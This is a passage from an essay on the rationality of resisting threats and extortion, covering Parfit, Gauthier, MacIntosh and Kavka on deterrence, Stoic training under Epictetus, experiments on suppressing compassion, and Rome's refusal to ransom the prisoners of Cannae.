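Parfit thought that ignoring threats only prevents losses, so it would not make anyone better off than they would be in a world without threats. He thought that if everyone ignored threats and carried out their own, they might all be worse off because the risks would be greater. In ordinary life, it would also be hard to show a threatener that one had come to ignore threats. Ignoring a few small threats would prove little, because someone who merely wanted to look immune would do the same.

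### Whether a good plan makes the act rational

Parfit concluded that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. The father is right to drink the drug, but his actions under its influence are still irrational. The islander is right to become a threat-ignorer, because this gives him an excellent chance of ending his slavery at a small risk. But his refusal to give up the coconut is irrational, because it is disastrous for him and better for nobody.

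The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, because he thought people who choose the best act at every moment often end up worse off. *Assure and Threaten* (1994) describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would gain if they harvested both crops together. But once the first farmer's crop is in, he has nothing to gain by helping the second, since he is about to sell his farm and move to Florida. If the second farmer can see this, she will not help him, and both will harvest alone. Gauthier concluded that people should judge their acts as parts of a plan, so that the first farmer has good reason to keep his word.

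In 1984 he had applied this idea to nuclear deterrence. He argued that if making a threat offers the best prospects, it is also rational to carry it out when it fails to deter, provided the situation is as the threatener foresaw. He later accepted that the same reasoning applied to the island. The threat-ignorer knew that the other man might make a mistake and thought the risk worth taking, so it was rational for him to refuse and die.

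Suppose that a life of slavery is worth 10 to the islander, a free life 100 and death 0. If there is a one in ten chance that the bomb's owner will slip up, becoming a threat-ignorer is worth 90 on average, compared with 10 for remaining a slave. After a slip, he can either give up the coconut and return to slavery, for 10, or refuse and get 0. Gauthier, in his 1984 view, judges the refusal by the earlier comparison between 90 and 10, while Parfit considers only the choice between 0 and 10.

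David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, also denied that a rational intention makes the act rational, and argued that each should be judged on its own merits. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, sided with Gauthier in linking the two, though his concern was whether threats are morally permissible.

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about threats. He realised that when a threat fails, the person who made it learns that making it was a mistake. Suppose two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it fall apart if the other stops contributing. If the other stops anyway and the first carries out his threat, he loses a usable lane. He would have been better off making no threat and maintaining the lane alone. Gauthier's new test was whether keeping a commitment leaves people better off than if they had never made it. The farmer's promise passes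 because he has already had the help he wanted, but a failed threat normally does not.

He made an exception for general policies. A company that always retaliates against price cuts may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. But this exception did not cover what he called "apocalyptic" threats, which would require the threatener to ruin themselves if the threat failed. No policy could make up for such a loss, and rational people who knew this could not sincerely make the threat.

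Gauthier was mainly discussing people who make threats, but his test can be applied to the islander. If the fatal threat comes on the islander's first day of freedom, refusing leaves him with a total of 0, compared with 10 if he had remained a slave, so by this test he should hand over the coconut. If he has already enjoyed years of freedom worth 30, refusing leaves him with 30, so he should refuse even though he will die.

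In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit attacked a closely related view from a separate reply Gauthier had written to him. Suppose that becoming a threat-ignorer once saved the islander's life, but a rescue party has just landed and he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. It would be absurd for him to die because ignoring threats had helped him in the past. Gauthier could say instead that people should act on a disposition only while having it still benefits them. But then the farmer could break his promise as soon as his own crop was harvested, and Gauthier's main aim was to show that keeping such promises is rational.

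Parfit also gave a version of the robbery in which the robber sees the father take the drug and knows what it does, so the father's behaviour no longer has to convince him of anything. The father then beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts do no good, but Gauthier would have to call them rational because they result from a useful state of mind. Parfit's view that they are regrettable side effects is much easier to believe.

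Parfit has the stronger argument, but Gauthier identified a real difficulty. If the islander would reconsider whenever refusing became fatal, the bomb's owner would know this and keep threatening him. The islander is therefore safe only if he cannot reconsider even then, when he has the most reason to.

### Changing what one wants

In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Duncan MacIntosh tried to solve this difficulty by changing the person's preferences. He began with Mark Vorobej's objection to Gauthier's 1984 view. Before a nuclear attack, a country benefits from being disposed to retaliate. Once attacked, it would do better with a disposition not to retaliate, so by Gauthier's own standard it should switch. MacIntosh considered whether the original disposition could be like a doomsday machine inside a person's head that nobody could turn off. This might deter an attack, but the person would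 not really be choosing to retaliate when the machine went off.

MacIntosh proposed that the country should change what it wants. At first it wants as little harm as possible to everyone. The best way to achieve this may be to start wanting, above everything else, to retaliate if it is attacked. Its enemies can see that it would now be glad to retaliate, so they leave it alone. If they attack anyway, retaliating is rational in the ordinary sense, because it is what the country most wants. Kavka and Lewis had considered a similar idea and objected that a new wish for revenge might conflict with everything else the country wanted. MacIntosh replied that the country would have to rearrange all its preferences so that the wish for revenge came first.

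Another objection, which Kroon discusses in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, is that a rational person cannot have senseless and destructive revenge as a goal. MacIntosh asked only whether changing one's preferences serves the preferences one starts with. In any case, the objection is weaker when applied to victims of extortion. They would only have to value something less, and people can differ a good deal in what they value without being irrational.

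MacIntosh's argument implies that caring less is a rational policy for an owner under threat. In his example, a stranger will give you something you badly want, but only if you come to badly want not to have it. He thinks you should make the change, because you wanted to have the thing and you will have it. Similarly, people make wills because they want their families to have the money, although they will not be there to enjoy seeing it. He accepts that the change would be a mistake if you had also wanted to enjoy the gift.

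This qualification matters a great deal for human-centred owners. If the father wants only that his children survive, and they will survive only if he stops caring about them, MacIntosh's argument implies that he should stop. But most parents also want to go on loving their children, and want someone to look after them once the robber has gone. By MacIntosh's own standard, a change that saved the children from the robber but left them neglected might not be worth making.

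If becoming a threat-ignorer means coming to prefer refusal to survival, MacIntosh's view also has an implication for the island:

| View | Is it rational to refuse to give up the coconut? |
|---|---|
| Parfit | No, because refusing is disastrous and helps nobody |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Yes, because the plan was the best choice when he made it |
| Gauthier in 1994 | Only if he is still better off overall than if he had never adopted the plan |
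| MacIntosh | Yes, because he now prefers refusing threats to staying alive |

### Kavka's argument for becoming a worse person

Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, had asked whether such changes could be morally right. He imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. He called this a special deterrent situation. Someone is in one if they reasonably and correctly believe four things:

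1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, they probably have to intend to harm innocent people if it takes place.
2. This intention would very probably prevent the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence or less.
4. If the offence took place anyway, they would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

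Bluffing must also be unlikely to work. Kavka thought it usually would work, so real cases would be rare, though leaks and spies might make bluffing too risky for a nuclear power.

He then assumed that when disaster and serious injustice are likely, people morally should do whatever has the best expected consequences, as long as it involves at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing innocent people. This assumption leads to three paradoxes.

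The first is that it can be right to intend to do something that it would be wrong to do, although most people assume that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. In this situation the intention does good by preventing the attack, and if the attack is prevented, nobody carries out the intention.

According to the second paradox, a rational and morally good person cannot form this intention, even though forming it would be right. They know that they would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, so they cannot sincerely intend to. A vengeful person could form the intention easily.

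The third paradox follows from the other two. If good people ought to form the intention to retaliate but cannot do so as they are, it may be right for them to corrupt themselves. They would have to start a process, such as a programme of re-education, that would make them care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka compares them to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college in the hope of picking up the habits of hard-working classmates. Military theorists had already suggested delegating retaliation to machines or to people eager for revenge. Kavka pointed out that people could also delegate it to their own future selves.

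This conflicts with what he called the Virtue Preservation Principle, which holds that it is wrong to make oneself less virtuous on purpose. The principle is attractive because a person who stops being good may stop caring about all their other duties. But people who refuse to become worse when nothing else will prevent a catastrophe may seem to care more about their own purity than about everyone who will die.

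The philosopher Thomas Nagel had argued that it makes no sense to speak of justifiably sacrificing one's integrity, because people who do what is justified keep their integrity. Kavka replied that someone can do the right thing by starting a process that later makes them a worse person. But he remained uneasy, and admitted that he had no entirely satisfactory solution. He imagined one person who refuses to be corrupted, another who succeeds in corrupting themselves, and a third who sincerely tries but is too good to succeed. People tend to admire the third most, even though that person fails.

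### From making threats to receiving them

Kavka's country makes a threat to prevent an attack, whereas a victim of extortion is the one being threatened. If a parent refuses to pay a ransom, any killing would be done by the kidnapper, so the parent can intend to refuse without intending to harm innocent people. This removes much of what makes Kavka's case disturbing. Refusing could still be wrong, and Parfit thought it would be if one's children would die as a result. But Kavka's moral assumption applies only where a catastrophe is likely, so it doesn't justify people damaging their characters to protect their savings.

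The difficulty of forming the intention does apply to kidnapping. Parents who know that they would have overwhelming reason to pay cannot sincerely intend not to, so they may have to become different people before a kidnapper will believe them. Kavka also credits Donald Regan with a simpler way to reach the third paradox, in which a villain demands as ransom that a good man corrupt himself, and will otherwise kill a great many hostages.

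Parfit has a similar example in *Reasons and Persons*. A criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The criminal will later use the film to threaten the man's career, and the man knows he will commit minor crimes to save it. Parfit thinks the man should still agree to be filmed. Giving in to an extortionist can therefore change a person's values, and an owner choosing between hardening and giving in may be choosing between two kinds of damage.

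In a footnote, Kavka mentions a doctor who suppresses normal sympathy for patients in unavoidable pain to treat them better. He suggests that defenders of the Virtue Preservation Principle could allow this because it changes only the doctor's feelings, not how the doctor is disposed to act. An owner who became less afraid for a hostage but still did everything possible to protect the hostage would be like the doctor. Whether people can dull their feelings and keep the disposition is a question for psychological experiments.

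### How long the change must last

The father needs to be immune to threats for only a few minutes, because the police are coming and the robber cannot wait. Parfit thinks that if the father had to choose a state of mind for the rest of his life, he would do better to stay sane and hand over the gold. The islander must keep ignoring threats for as long as the other man has the bomb. Kavka's country may be in a similar position, because Kavka argues that it could be wrong for people who are already partly corrupt to reform if their corruption prevents the attack.

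The ideal change would be impossible to undo during the threat and easy to undo afterwards. The drug comes close, since the father cannot stop its effect and it wears off on its own. Changing what people love is much less convenient. Parfit observes that the deepest motives take a long time to alter, so a parent could not stop loving a child in the five minutes that a robber allows. A parent who did so over several years might need as long to reverse the change.

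Repeated extortion makes even the drug unattractive. If robbers came every week, the father would regularly be out of his mind, and the risk that he would hurt his children would add up. Suppose each dose carries a 1% chance of seriously injuring a child. One dose is well worth taking to avoid a likely massacre, but a dose every week for a year would bring the chance of at least one such injury to about 41%. A permanent change would avoid the weekly doses, but it would also affect every day when no robber came.

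### Whether the change can be limited to threats

The islander's change by definition affects only how he responds to threats, so he can still build a shelter or treat a wound as carefully as before. But he resists a threat over a coconut just as he resists one worth resisting. The rigidity that freed him from slavery also kills him, but an exception for cases in which refusing would be disastrous would make him a slave again, because refusing a man with a bomb is always disastrous.

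The drug has the opposite fault, because it affects everything the father does. MacIntosh's changed preferences look better in theory. The country in his example still wants to minimize harm except after an attack, and a parent could likewise want a child to be safe except when someone was demanding money.

Parfit gives a reason to doubt that human love could switch off only in response to threats. He imagines a mother, Clare, who would save her own child instead of several strangers, although she believes that the strangers' deaths would be worse. He suggests it might be better if parents' love could "switch off" in the rare cases when more lives were at stake and otherwise stay much as it is, but he thinks such "fine-tuning" is impossible for human beings. His example doesn't involve extortion, but love that switched off only for kidnappers would need the same precision. If he is right,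 people who want to change only how they respond to threats should change their policy on paying, because changing what they love would probably also affect how they act when no one is threatening them.

### Whose values should judge the change

Anyone who expects their preferences to change must decide which ones should count. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) discuss this problem in their introduction to research on preference change. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, argues that the usual economic models cannot solve it, because the same model can describe two situations in which different choices are reasonable. Even when a person's aim stays fixed, which choice looks best can depend on when they judge it. Gauthier admits at the end of his 1994 paper that no account of rational choice can guarantee that a person's life will look best from every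 point in time.

MacIntosh answers that people should always act on the preferences they have when they choose. They then have reason to make the change under their old preferences, and no reason to reverse it under their new ones. He regards this as a strength, because the country will still be willing to retaliate after an attack. But it is a serious danger for an owner who wanted to keep a hostage safe. Someone who has stopped caring may be quite content with the result, like the owner who thought of unbuilt flood defences as a saving, but that contentment is not evidence that the change was a good idea.

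The father is easier to judge, because he has the same values before he takes the drug and after it wears off. If his children are alive, he can say taking the drug was worth it, judging by the same love that made him take it. Kavka also used the original values to assess a person who had corrupted themselves. He admired the person they had been for making the sacrifice but did not approve of what they had become.

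The original values are not always the right ones for judging a change in values. Kavka's lazy student may be glad to have become hard-working, and has reason to trust that judgement because he had always wanted to become like that. Victims of extortion, however, have not discovered anything wrong with loving their children or their town, and would not be thinking of changing if nobody had exploited that love. They changed to protect what they loved, so they should judge the change by the values they had before, and count what happens to the hostage in all the years when nobody makes a threat. They may no longer want to judge it this way, so someone who still has the old values needs the power to reverse the change, unless it wears off by itself.

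## Training oneself not to mind: the Stoics and experiments on compassion

Parfit's father needed a drug to stop a robber's threats from working on him. The Stoics, a school of philosophy founded in Athens around 300 BCE, thought people could become immune to threats through years of practice, while staying sane. Some of the fullest instructions come from Epictetus, who was born a slave in about 55 CE in what is now Turkey and grew up in a rich man's household in Rome. A modern edition of his *Enchiridion* repeats an apocryphal story that his master once tortured him by twisting his leg. Epictetus calmly warned him that it would break, and when it did, he reminded his master of the warning.

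### What a tyrant can take

Epictetus held that our opinions, impulses, desires and aversions are "up to us", while our bodies, possessions and reputations are not (*Handbook of Epictetus*). Other people are not up to us either. Someone who wants only what is up to them depends on nobody else to get it, but wanting anything else gives power to whoever controls it. In *The Discourses of Epictetus*, he says that people fear death, exile, prison and the loss of their property rather than the emperor himself, so anyone who controls these things becomes their master.

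In the opening chapter of the *Discourses*, Epictetus imagines a tyrant who demands a secret from a philosopher. The philosopher refuses, because keeping it is up to him. When the tyrant threatens to chain him, he replies that chains will hold his leg but that not even Zeus can overpower his will. When the tyrant threatens to behead him, he asks when he ever claimed that his head alone could not be cut off. In a later chapter, Epictetus grants that a man who can behead people deserves attention, much as a fever does, and recalls that the Romans had an altar to Fever.

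This tyrant threatens the philosopher's own body and wants him to do something shameful. A kidnapper usually threatens someone else and wants money, and a Stoic has much less reason to refuse to pay, because money is not up to us either. After a thief took his iron lamp, Epictetus decided to get an earthenware one. He also advised people to treat their bodies like a donkey, and to let go without a struggle if a soldier requisitions it. A Stoic in the position of Parfit's father would probably open the safe at once. The training that protects people from tyrants could therefore make them easy victims for ordinary extortionists, unless they think it is wrong to pay, for example because it would encourage more kidnappings.

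### Caring for things that are not good or bad

The Stoics believed that only good character is truly good and only bad character is truly bad. They called everything else "indifferent", meaning that it cannot make a life go well or badly. But they also thought it natural and reasonable to choose some of these things over others, and they called the ones worth choosing "preferred indifferents". Health is one, and so is the survival of one's family. A Stoic parent will go to great trouble to keep a child alive, but will not do wrong to save the child and will not regard the child's death as an evil.

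A traditional comparison is with an archer, who takes great care over each shot although wind may carry the arrow away. If it does, the archer has still shot well. Similarly, a parent who has called the doctor and sat up all night has done what a parent should, whether or not the child recovers. The *Handbook* says that people's relationships determine their duties, so a son should look after his father, even a bad one.

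A Stoic also has duties to the city. Epictetus admired Helvidius Priscus, a Roman senator whom the emperor Vespasian told to stay away from the Senate. Priscus answered that he had to attend as long as he was a senator, and that if anyone asked for his opinion he would have to say what he thought right. Vespasian threatened to kill him, and Priscus replied that he had never claimed to be immortal. Caring less about his own life, which Vespasian could hold hostage, let Priscus keep protecting something else he valued, the freedom of senators to speak.

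If Stoicism works as intended, threats should not affect a Stoic's ordinary decisions. The Stoic owner in the worked example would still pay for flood defences, because Stoics class the hostage's survival as "preferred". But Stoic training is riskier than becoming one of Parfit's threat-ignorers, who change only how they respond to threats. A Stoic changes how they think about everything outside their control, and relies on a sense of duty to keep their behaviour the same.

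### Whether a Stoic parent loves the child

In *The Handbook*, Epictetus starts the training with small things, such as a favorite cup. People should remind themselves that it is only a cup, so that they can bear it if it breaks. They should then work up to their families, reminding themselves when they embrace a wife or child that they are embracing a mortal. Another passage compares a wife and child to a shell that a ship's passenger picks up on the beach and must leave behind to run to the ship when the captain calls. Epictetus also advises people to comfort mourners, and even to groan along with them, but to take care not to groan inwardly.

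One objection is that a parent who thinks like this does not really love the child, because loving someone partly means being open to hurt from what happens to them. Parents who could lose a child without losing anything they counted as good seem to have protected themselves by giving up part of the relationship.

Epictetus discussed affection for one's children with a magistrate who was wretched about his own. When the man's little daughter was dangerously ill, he could not bear to stay with her, so he left the house until someone sent word that she had recovered. He thought this was natural for a father. Epictetus asked whether the girl's mother and nurse, who loved her too, should also have left. She would then have been alone because everyone who loved her was too upset to stay. He asked the man whether he would want his own family to love him like that when he was ill. Epictetus thought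 that affection for one's children was natural and good, but that running away was not affectionate. Elsewhere he says that Socrates loved his children, but as a free man who put his duty to the gods first.

The reply is convincing about the magistrate, whose distress made him less useful to his daughter. A calm parent might also deal better with a kidnapper. But Epictetus assumes that people can get rid of the distress and keep the affection, while his critics suspect that the two go together. A sense of duty may keep a parent at a bedside for a week, but it is less clear that duty without anguish would keep a parent searching for a missing child for ten years.

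### Losing interest without deciding to

A Stoic chooses to change, but people can also stop wanting things without choosing to. Elster (1983) took the title of *Sour Grapes* from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares that they are sour. He called such preferences adaptive, because they have adjusted to what is available, and described the difficulty they cause for anyone who judges a policy by whether people get what they want. Keeping the fox from the grapes seems harmless because he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he cannot have them. In the same way, people who have lived for years under threats to their town might come to believe that it was never worth defending. If someone then destroyed it, they might sincerely report that they had lost very little.

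Elster contrasted the fox's change of desire, which happens without his awareness, with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own wants. In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton counts Stoic and Buddhist methods as apparently rational planning of this kind, because they begin with a wish to have desires that fit the world.

Elster's main test is whether the new preference was shaped by a "drive" or by a "meta-preference", which is a preference about what to want. A mother who decides that she would like to be less anxious about a threatened son, and practises until she is, has planned her character. If she merely notices one day that she has stopped telephoning him, a drive probably caused the change. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) also records two differences that Elster noticed between sour grapes and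 character planning. Sour grapes usually make people think less of what they cannot have, whereas planning makes them think more of what they can have. People with sour grapes also tend to "overshoot", giving up more than their situation requires. An owner who overshot in response to threats would neglect the hostage even when nobody was threatening it.

Colburn complains that Elster draws the line in several different places. At one point Elster contrasts conscious with unconscious change, but people become hungry or sleepy without planning it, and nobody thinks worse of those desires. Colburn also takes an objection to the test of meta-preferences from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband may dislike washing the dishes and also wish she had no such disobedient feelings. If she gets rid of the dislike, a meta-preference has shaped her wants, but that hardly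 makes her freer. A victim of extortion might likewise train themselves not to care because years of threats had taught them that they shouldn't.

Colburn proposes asking whether a person could keep a preference after learning what explains it. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he realised that he thought so only because they were out of reach, but a Stoic can say openly that fear of tyrants led to the training and still remain calm. This is a better test of whether people's preferences are their own, but it does not show whether the hostage is safe, because an owner might know exactly why they had hardened themselves and still neglect the hostage.

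People may also find it hard to make themselves care less on purpose. Elster came to think that he had been too enthusiastic about people choosing their own characters, and saw "hubris" in the idea of being master of one's soul. Some states, such as sleep, are hard to reach by aiming at them directly. Not caring about somebody may be another, since trying hard not to care requires keeping that person in mind.

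### Feeling less when feeling is expensive

Psychologists have studied whether people dull their compassion when it could leave them worse off, though they have not tested Stoics facing extortion. Some earlier experiments had found that people feel less for a group of victims than for a single one. One explanation is that emotions respond poorly to numbers. In *Escaping Affect*, Cameron and Payne (2011) suspected instead that people hold back their compassion because they expect to be overwhelmed or to have to pay.

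In one experiment, 120 American students saw pictures of either one child or eight children from Darfur, a region of Sudan at war. Half expected only to rate their feelings, and the other half also expected to say how much they would donate. Among students who saw eight children, those who expected a request for money reported less compassion. Among those who saw one child, expecting a request made no clear difference. The number of children changed the effect of expecting a request only slightly, accounting for about 4% of the variation in compassion that the other factors left unexplained.

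In a second experiment, 60 students moved a sliding scale for a minute to show how upset they felt. Those who were good at managing their emotions felt less upset when they saw more children, but those who were bad at it did not. The students' feelings failed to grow for the larger groups, and they never felt a surge of emotion that they then had to suppress.

The third experiment came closest to Stoic practice. Cameron and Payne told some of 112 students to adopt "a detached and unemotional attitude" and the rest to let themselves feel whatever they felt. The detached students ended up more upset about one child than about eight, while the others responded about equally to both. But the instruction to be detached did not reliably make students less upset about eight children, and it made almost no difference to those who saw one child. Cameron and Payne had expected the single-child result,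 because they thought one child would not seem overwhelming enough to call for much effort. That result matters for extortion because a hostage is often one particular person whose name and face the owner knows.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the first experiment online with 1,177 Americans and did not find the effect that Cameron and Payne had reported. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request for money. Unlike the original, the new study was large enough to detect even a small effect.

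The failure may have occurred because the two groups differed too little. Most of the participants who heard nothing about donations expected a request anyway, probably because the pictures looked like a charity appeal. But when Hagman and colleagues compared people by what they said they had expected, those expecting a request reported slightly more compassion, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They also found no sign that skill at managing emotions changed how people responded to the number of victims. Paul Slovic, a member of the team, had proposed the rival explanation that emotions respond poorly to numbers, but the result does not support a collapse of compassion under either explanation. The team did not repeat the experiment in which students tried to be detached.

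In Cameron's doctoral dissertation, *Situating moral sentiments* (2013), raising the cost of helping did not change the emotions people reported, but it did make people who were already afraid of feeling compassion quicker to avoid images of homeless people in a computer task. If threats have the same effect, they may harden mainly the people who were already wary of caring.

People may also help less while still caring as much. *Helping one or helping many* (2019) combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that people were less willing to help larger groups of victims, and helped them less. It found no significant change in their concern for the victims. They seem to have expected helping to be less satisfying and to do less good. Similarly, a family that stops campaigning for a hostage after several years may have lost hope but still care as much as ever.

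### Doctors, carers and the use of calm

People who look after others for a living see suffering every day, so they have a stronger reason than students to become detached. Cameron and Payne cite research in which carers responsible for more people tended to report more compassion fatigue, a loss of sensitivity to the people they are supposed to help. Mental effort may be part of the reason. *Empathy is hard work* argues that people avoid empathy because it is tiring, quite apart from any money it costs them or distress it causes.

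Cameron writes in an article on his research that doctors often have to give painful treatment and learn to suppress their empathy for pain automatically. This may protect them, since carers who feel more compassion tend to burn out more. But he also mentions a study in which patients who received less compassionate care reported more intense pain. The doctor in Kavka's footnote, who suppresses sympathy to treat patients better, may therefore also do some harm.

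There is some evidence that staying calm helps people to care, as Epictetus thought. *Applied evolutionary psychology in moral education* followed people in compassion training. Those who engaged with it more showed more development in helpful and ethical behaviour, and better control of their emotions accounted for part of the link. But people who were already kind and calm may have taken the training more seriously.

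The experiments with the children from Darfur produced similar results, almost incidentally. In Cameron and Payne's second experiment, students who managed their emotions well felt somewhat more for the children overall, though the difference could have been due to chance. Hagman and colleagues also found more compassion among people who had less difficulty with their emotions. People who trust themselves to cope with distress may not need to avoid those who cause it, whereas the magistrate left his daughter because he could not cope with his.

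However, being able to calm oneself differs from being indifferent. These results all concern people who can manage their feelings and may choose not to. None involves people who have trained themselves for years to believe that a loved one's death is not an evil, or people who have lived under repeated threats.

### How far the numbness spreads

The third Darfur experiment gives some direct evidence of spillover. After showing the students the pictures, Cameron and Payne asked about their general mood. Among students who saw eight children, those who had tried to be detached reported weaker feelings overall, pleasant and unpleasant combined. The gap was moderate, about 0.6 standard deviations. There was no gap among students who saw one child, but the statistical evidence that the gap depended on the number of children was weak. The students answered right after seeing the pictures, so the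 numbness may have lasted only minutes.

Suppressing compassion may also affect how people see their own morality. For *The cost of callousness* (2012), Cameron and Payne showed people 15 pictures of subjects such as crying babies, homeless people and victims of war. They asked some participants to suppress compassion, others to suppress distress, and the rest to feel whatever came to them. They then measured how much the participants cared about being moral and how strictly they thought people should follow moral rules.

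Among people who had suppressed compassion, those who still cared about being moral seemed more willing to bend the rules, while those who still believed in strict rules seemed to care less about being moral. The Association for Psychological Science's *Suppressing Feelings of Compassion Makes People Feel Less Moral* reports Cameron's explanation that people who stifle compassion feel a conflict with their principles and adjust their attitudes to remove it. This result is narrower than a general loss of morality. The study measured opinions immediately after a slideshow and did not test whether participants would neglect a real person. Cameron calls it speculative to suppose that constantly suppressing compassion would lower a profession's moral standards.

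People who had suppressed distress showed no such trade-off. If that result is reliable, which feeling the owner tries to suppress matters a good deal. Parents who try to calm their own panic are doing what Epictetus wanted of the magistrate, and may be better able to look after their child. If they try to feel less sympathy for the child instead, they risk changing how they behave even when no one is making threats.

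The case for spillover in individuals therefore rests on short experiments, without threats, that found a moderate dulling of mood and a shift in moral attitudes. Neither finding measures the share of ordinary decisions that hardening would affect, which the worked example needs. The experiments do not support the example's assumption of total spillover, but they do not justify assuming none either. Until a study follows people under real threats for years, an owner who wants to resist extortion has better reason to practise staying calm than to try to care less about what is threatened.

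## Rome's refusal to ransom the prisoners of Cannae

A government that refuses to pay a ransom risks other people's lives, unlike a Stoic who defies a tyrant and risks his own. The Roman Senate faced this decision in August 216 BCE, after Hannibal, the general leading Carthage's invasion of Italy, destroyed a Roman army at Cannae, in the south of the country. Livy's *History of Rome* gives the number killed as about 50,000. Hannibal had also captured several thousand men, and he offered to sell them back.

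Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BCE, used the story as one example of what made the Roman state strong. Livy, writing nearly two centuries after the battle, told it at greater length and included speeches for and against paying the ransom.

### The offer and the debate

According to Livy, Hannibal freed Rome's captured Italian allies without a ransom and told the Roman prisoners that his war with Rome was not a fight to the death. He set their ransom at 300 silver coins per infantryman, 500 per cavalryman and 100 per slave. The prisoners chose ten delegates to go to Rome, who swore to return. A Carthaginian noble called Carthalo went with them to propose peace if the Romans seemed ready for it. Rome's dictator, a temporary commander with emergency powers, ordered Carthalo to leave Roman territory before nightfall but let the delegates address the Senate.

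Polybius puts the number of prisoners at 8,000 and the ransom at three minae (300 drachmas) each. A talent was 60 minae, so ransoming them all would have cost 400 talents.

In Livy's account, the delegates' leader, Marcus Junius, argued that the prisoners were not cowards. Many had fought until nightfall and surrendered only after the enemy surrounded their camp and cut off the water. Others had been guarding the camp during the battle. He reminded the senators that earlier Romans had paid gold to the Gauls and sent envoys to arrange a ransom with Pyrrhus, a Greek king who invaded Italy. He added that ransomed men would fight harder out of gratitude.

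Junius also argued that ransoming the prisoners would cost no more than the state had just spent on buying slaves to serve as soldiers. Rome was so short of men that it had enrolled some boys under seventeen and had bought and armed 8,000 slaves at public expense, after asking each whether he was willing to serve. Most translators take a remark by Livy himself to mean that the state preferred the slaves even though the prisoners would have been cheaper. One English version takes it to mean that slave soldiers would be cheaper to ransom if the enemy captured them. On the usual reading, Rome was not looking for the cheapest soldiers. But it had already spent the money on the slaves, and Livy says the senators were afraid of emptying the treasury.

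Some senators wanted the state to pay the ransom, while others wanted the families to pay, with treasury loans for those who had no cash. Titus Manlius Torquatus, whom some people thought too strict, opposed any ransom. He said that 7,000 armed men had been in the camp the night after the battle, while most of the enemy were resting. The officer Publius Sempronius Tuditanus had urged them to break out, but only 600 followed him, and they had to force their way past comrades who tried to stop them. The rest surrendered within two hours of the enemy's approach the next morning. Torquatus concluded that they had given up their citizenship and become slaves of the Carthaginians.

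The Senate refused the ransom. Livy gives two reasons: Rome had never been generous to its captured soldiers, and the ransom would have been expensive for the treasury and useful to Hannibal, who was rumoured to be short of money.

### What the refusal was meant to achieve

Polybius thought Hannibal wanted to raise money and to weaken the Romans' fighting spirit by showing them that they could lose a battle and still get home safely. The Senate hoped to defeat both aims by refusing to pay the ransom.

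The refusal probably cost Hannibal less than 400 talents, because he had other buyers. Plutarch reports in his biography *Marcellus* that the prisoners' captors killed some of them and sold others outside Italy. In *Vente et rançonnement du butin humain des armées romaines*, a study of how Roman armies sold and ransomed their captives, Robert finds that ransoms roughly equaled the price of a slave. If the same was true of Hannibal's captives, he lost only the difference between that price and the lower price dealers paid for slaves in bulk.

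Cannae is also an impure case of extortion because Hannibal could profit from selling the prisoners as slaves even if nobody in Rome wanted them back. A threat to kill prisoners he could have sold would be a clearer case, but neither Polybius nor Livy says that he made one.

The effect on Roman soldiers probably mattered more. A soldier trapped in a camp like the one at Cannae could try to break out at night or wait and surrender. If he expected to be ransomed for 300 coins and home within weeks, he had little reason to risk his life breaking out with Tuditanus. Polybius says the Romans now made it a legal duty for their troops to conquer or die, since they could expect no rescue if they lost. Rome's refusal came too late to deter Hannibal from taking these men, and it sacrificed them to change how other soldiers would behave.

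There is little evidence that the refusal worked. Polybius says the Romans' resolve dejected Hannibal more than his victory had pleased him, but Polybius was telling the story to praise that resolve, which gave him a reason to end it this way. The slaves Rome enlisted did prove to be good soldiers. Kadleck describes in *Gracchus and the Slave Army* how they earned their freedom by winning a brilliant victory over the Carthaginians at Beneventum.

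### How far to trust the accounts

Polybius and Livy both had reasons to make Rome look good. The reference entry *Polybius (1)* says that the Romans deported him from Greece after 168 BCE and he then became close to the Roman statesman Scipio Aemilianus. *The Limits of Brilliance*, a study of Hannibal's supply problems, treats Polybius as the slightly more important source for the war and calls Livy "unapologetically patriotic". According to *Polybius and Livy on Fabius and Scipio*, scholars often say that Polybius concentrated on politics while Livy produced moral examples.

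Livy knew of a rival version of the story, and said it was easier to be astonished by the disagreements than to decide what was true. Aulus Gellius's *Noctes Atticae*, a Roman miscellany from the second century CE, has another version.

| Account | Delegates | Hannibal's offer | Delegates who tried to evade their oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polybius | 10 | 3 minae a man | 1, whom the Romans sent back in irons |
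| Livy, main version | 10 | 300 coins for infantry, 500 for cavalry | 1, whom the Senate sent back under guard |
| Livy, rival version | 10, then 3 more | ransom, with no price given | 10, whom the Senate narrowly voted not to hand over |
| Gellius | 10 | an exchange, with silver for any surplus prisoners | 2, who stayed in Rome |

All four versions agree that Hannibal made an offer, that delegates brought it to Rome and that the Senate turned it down, so these points are fairly safe. The numbers are less certain. Wickham (2014) warns in *The enslavement of war captives by the Romans to 146 BC* that ancient writers often exaggerated how many captives an army took and left out what became of them.

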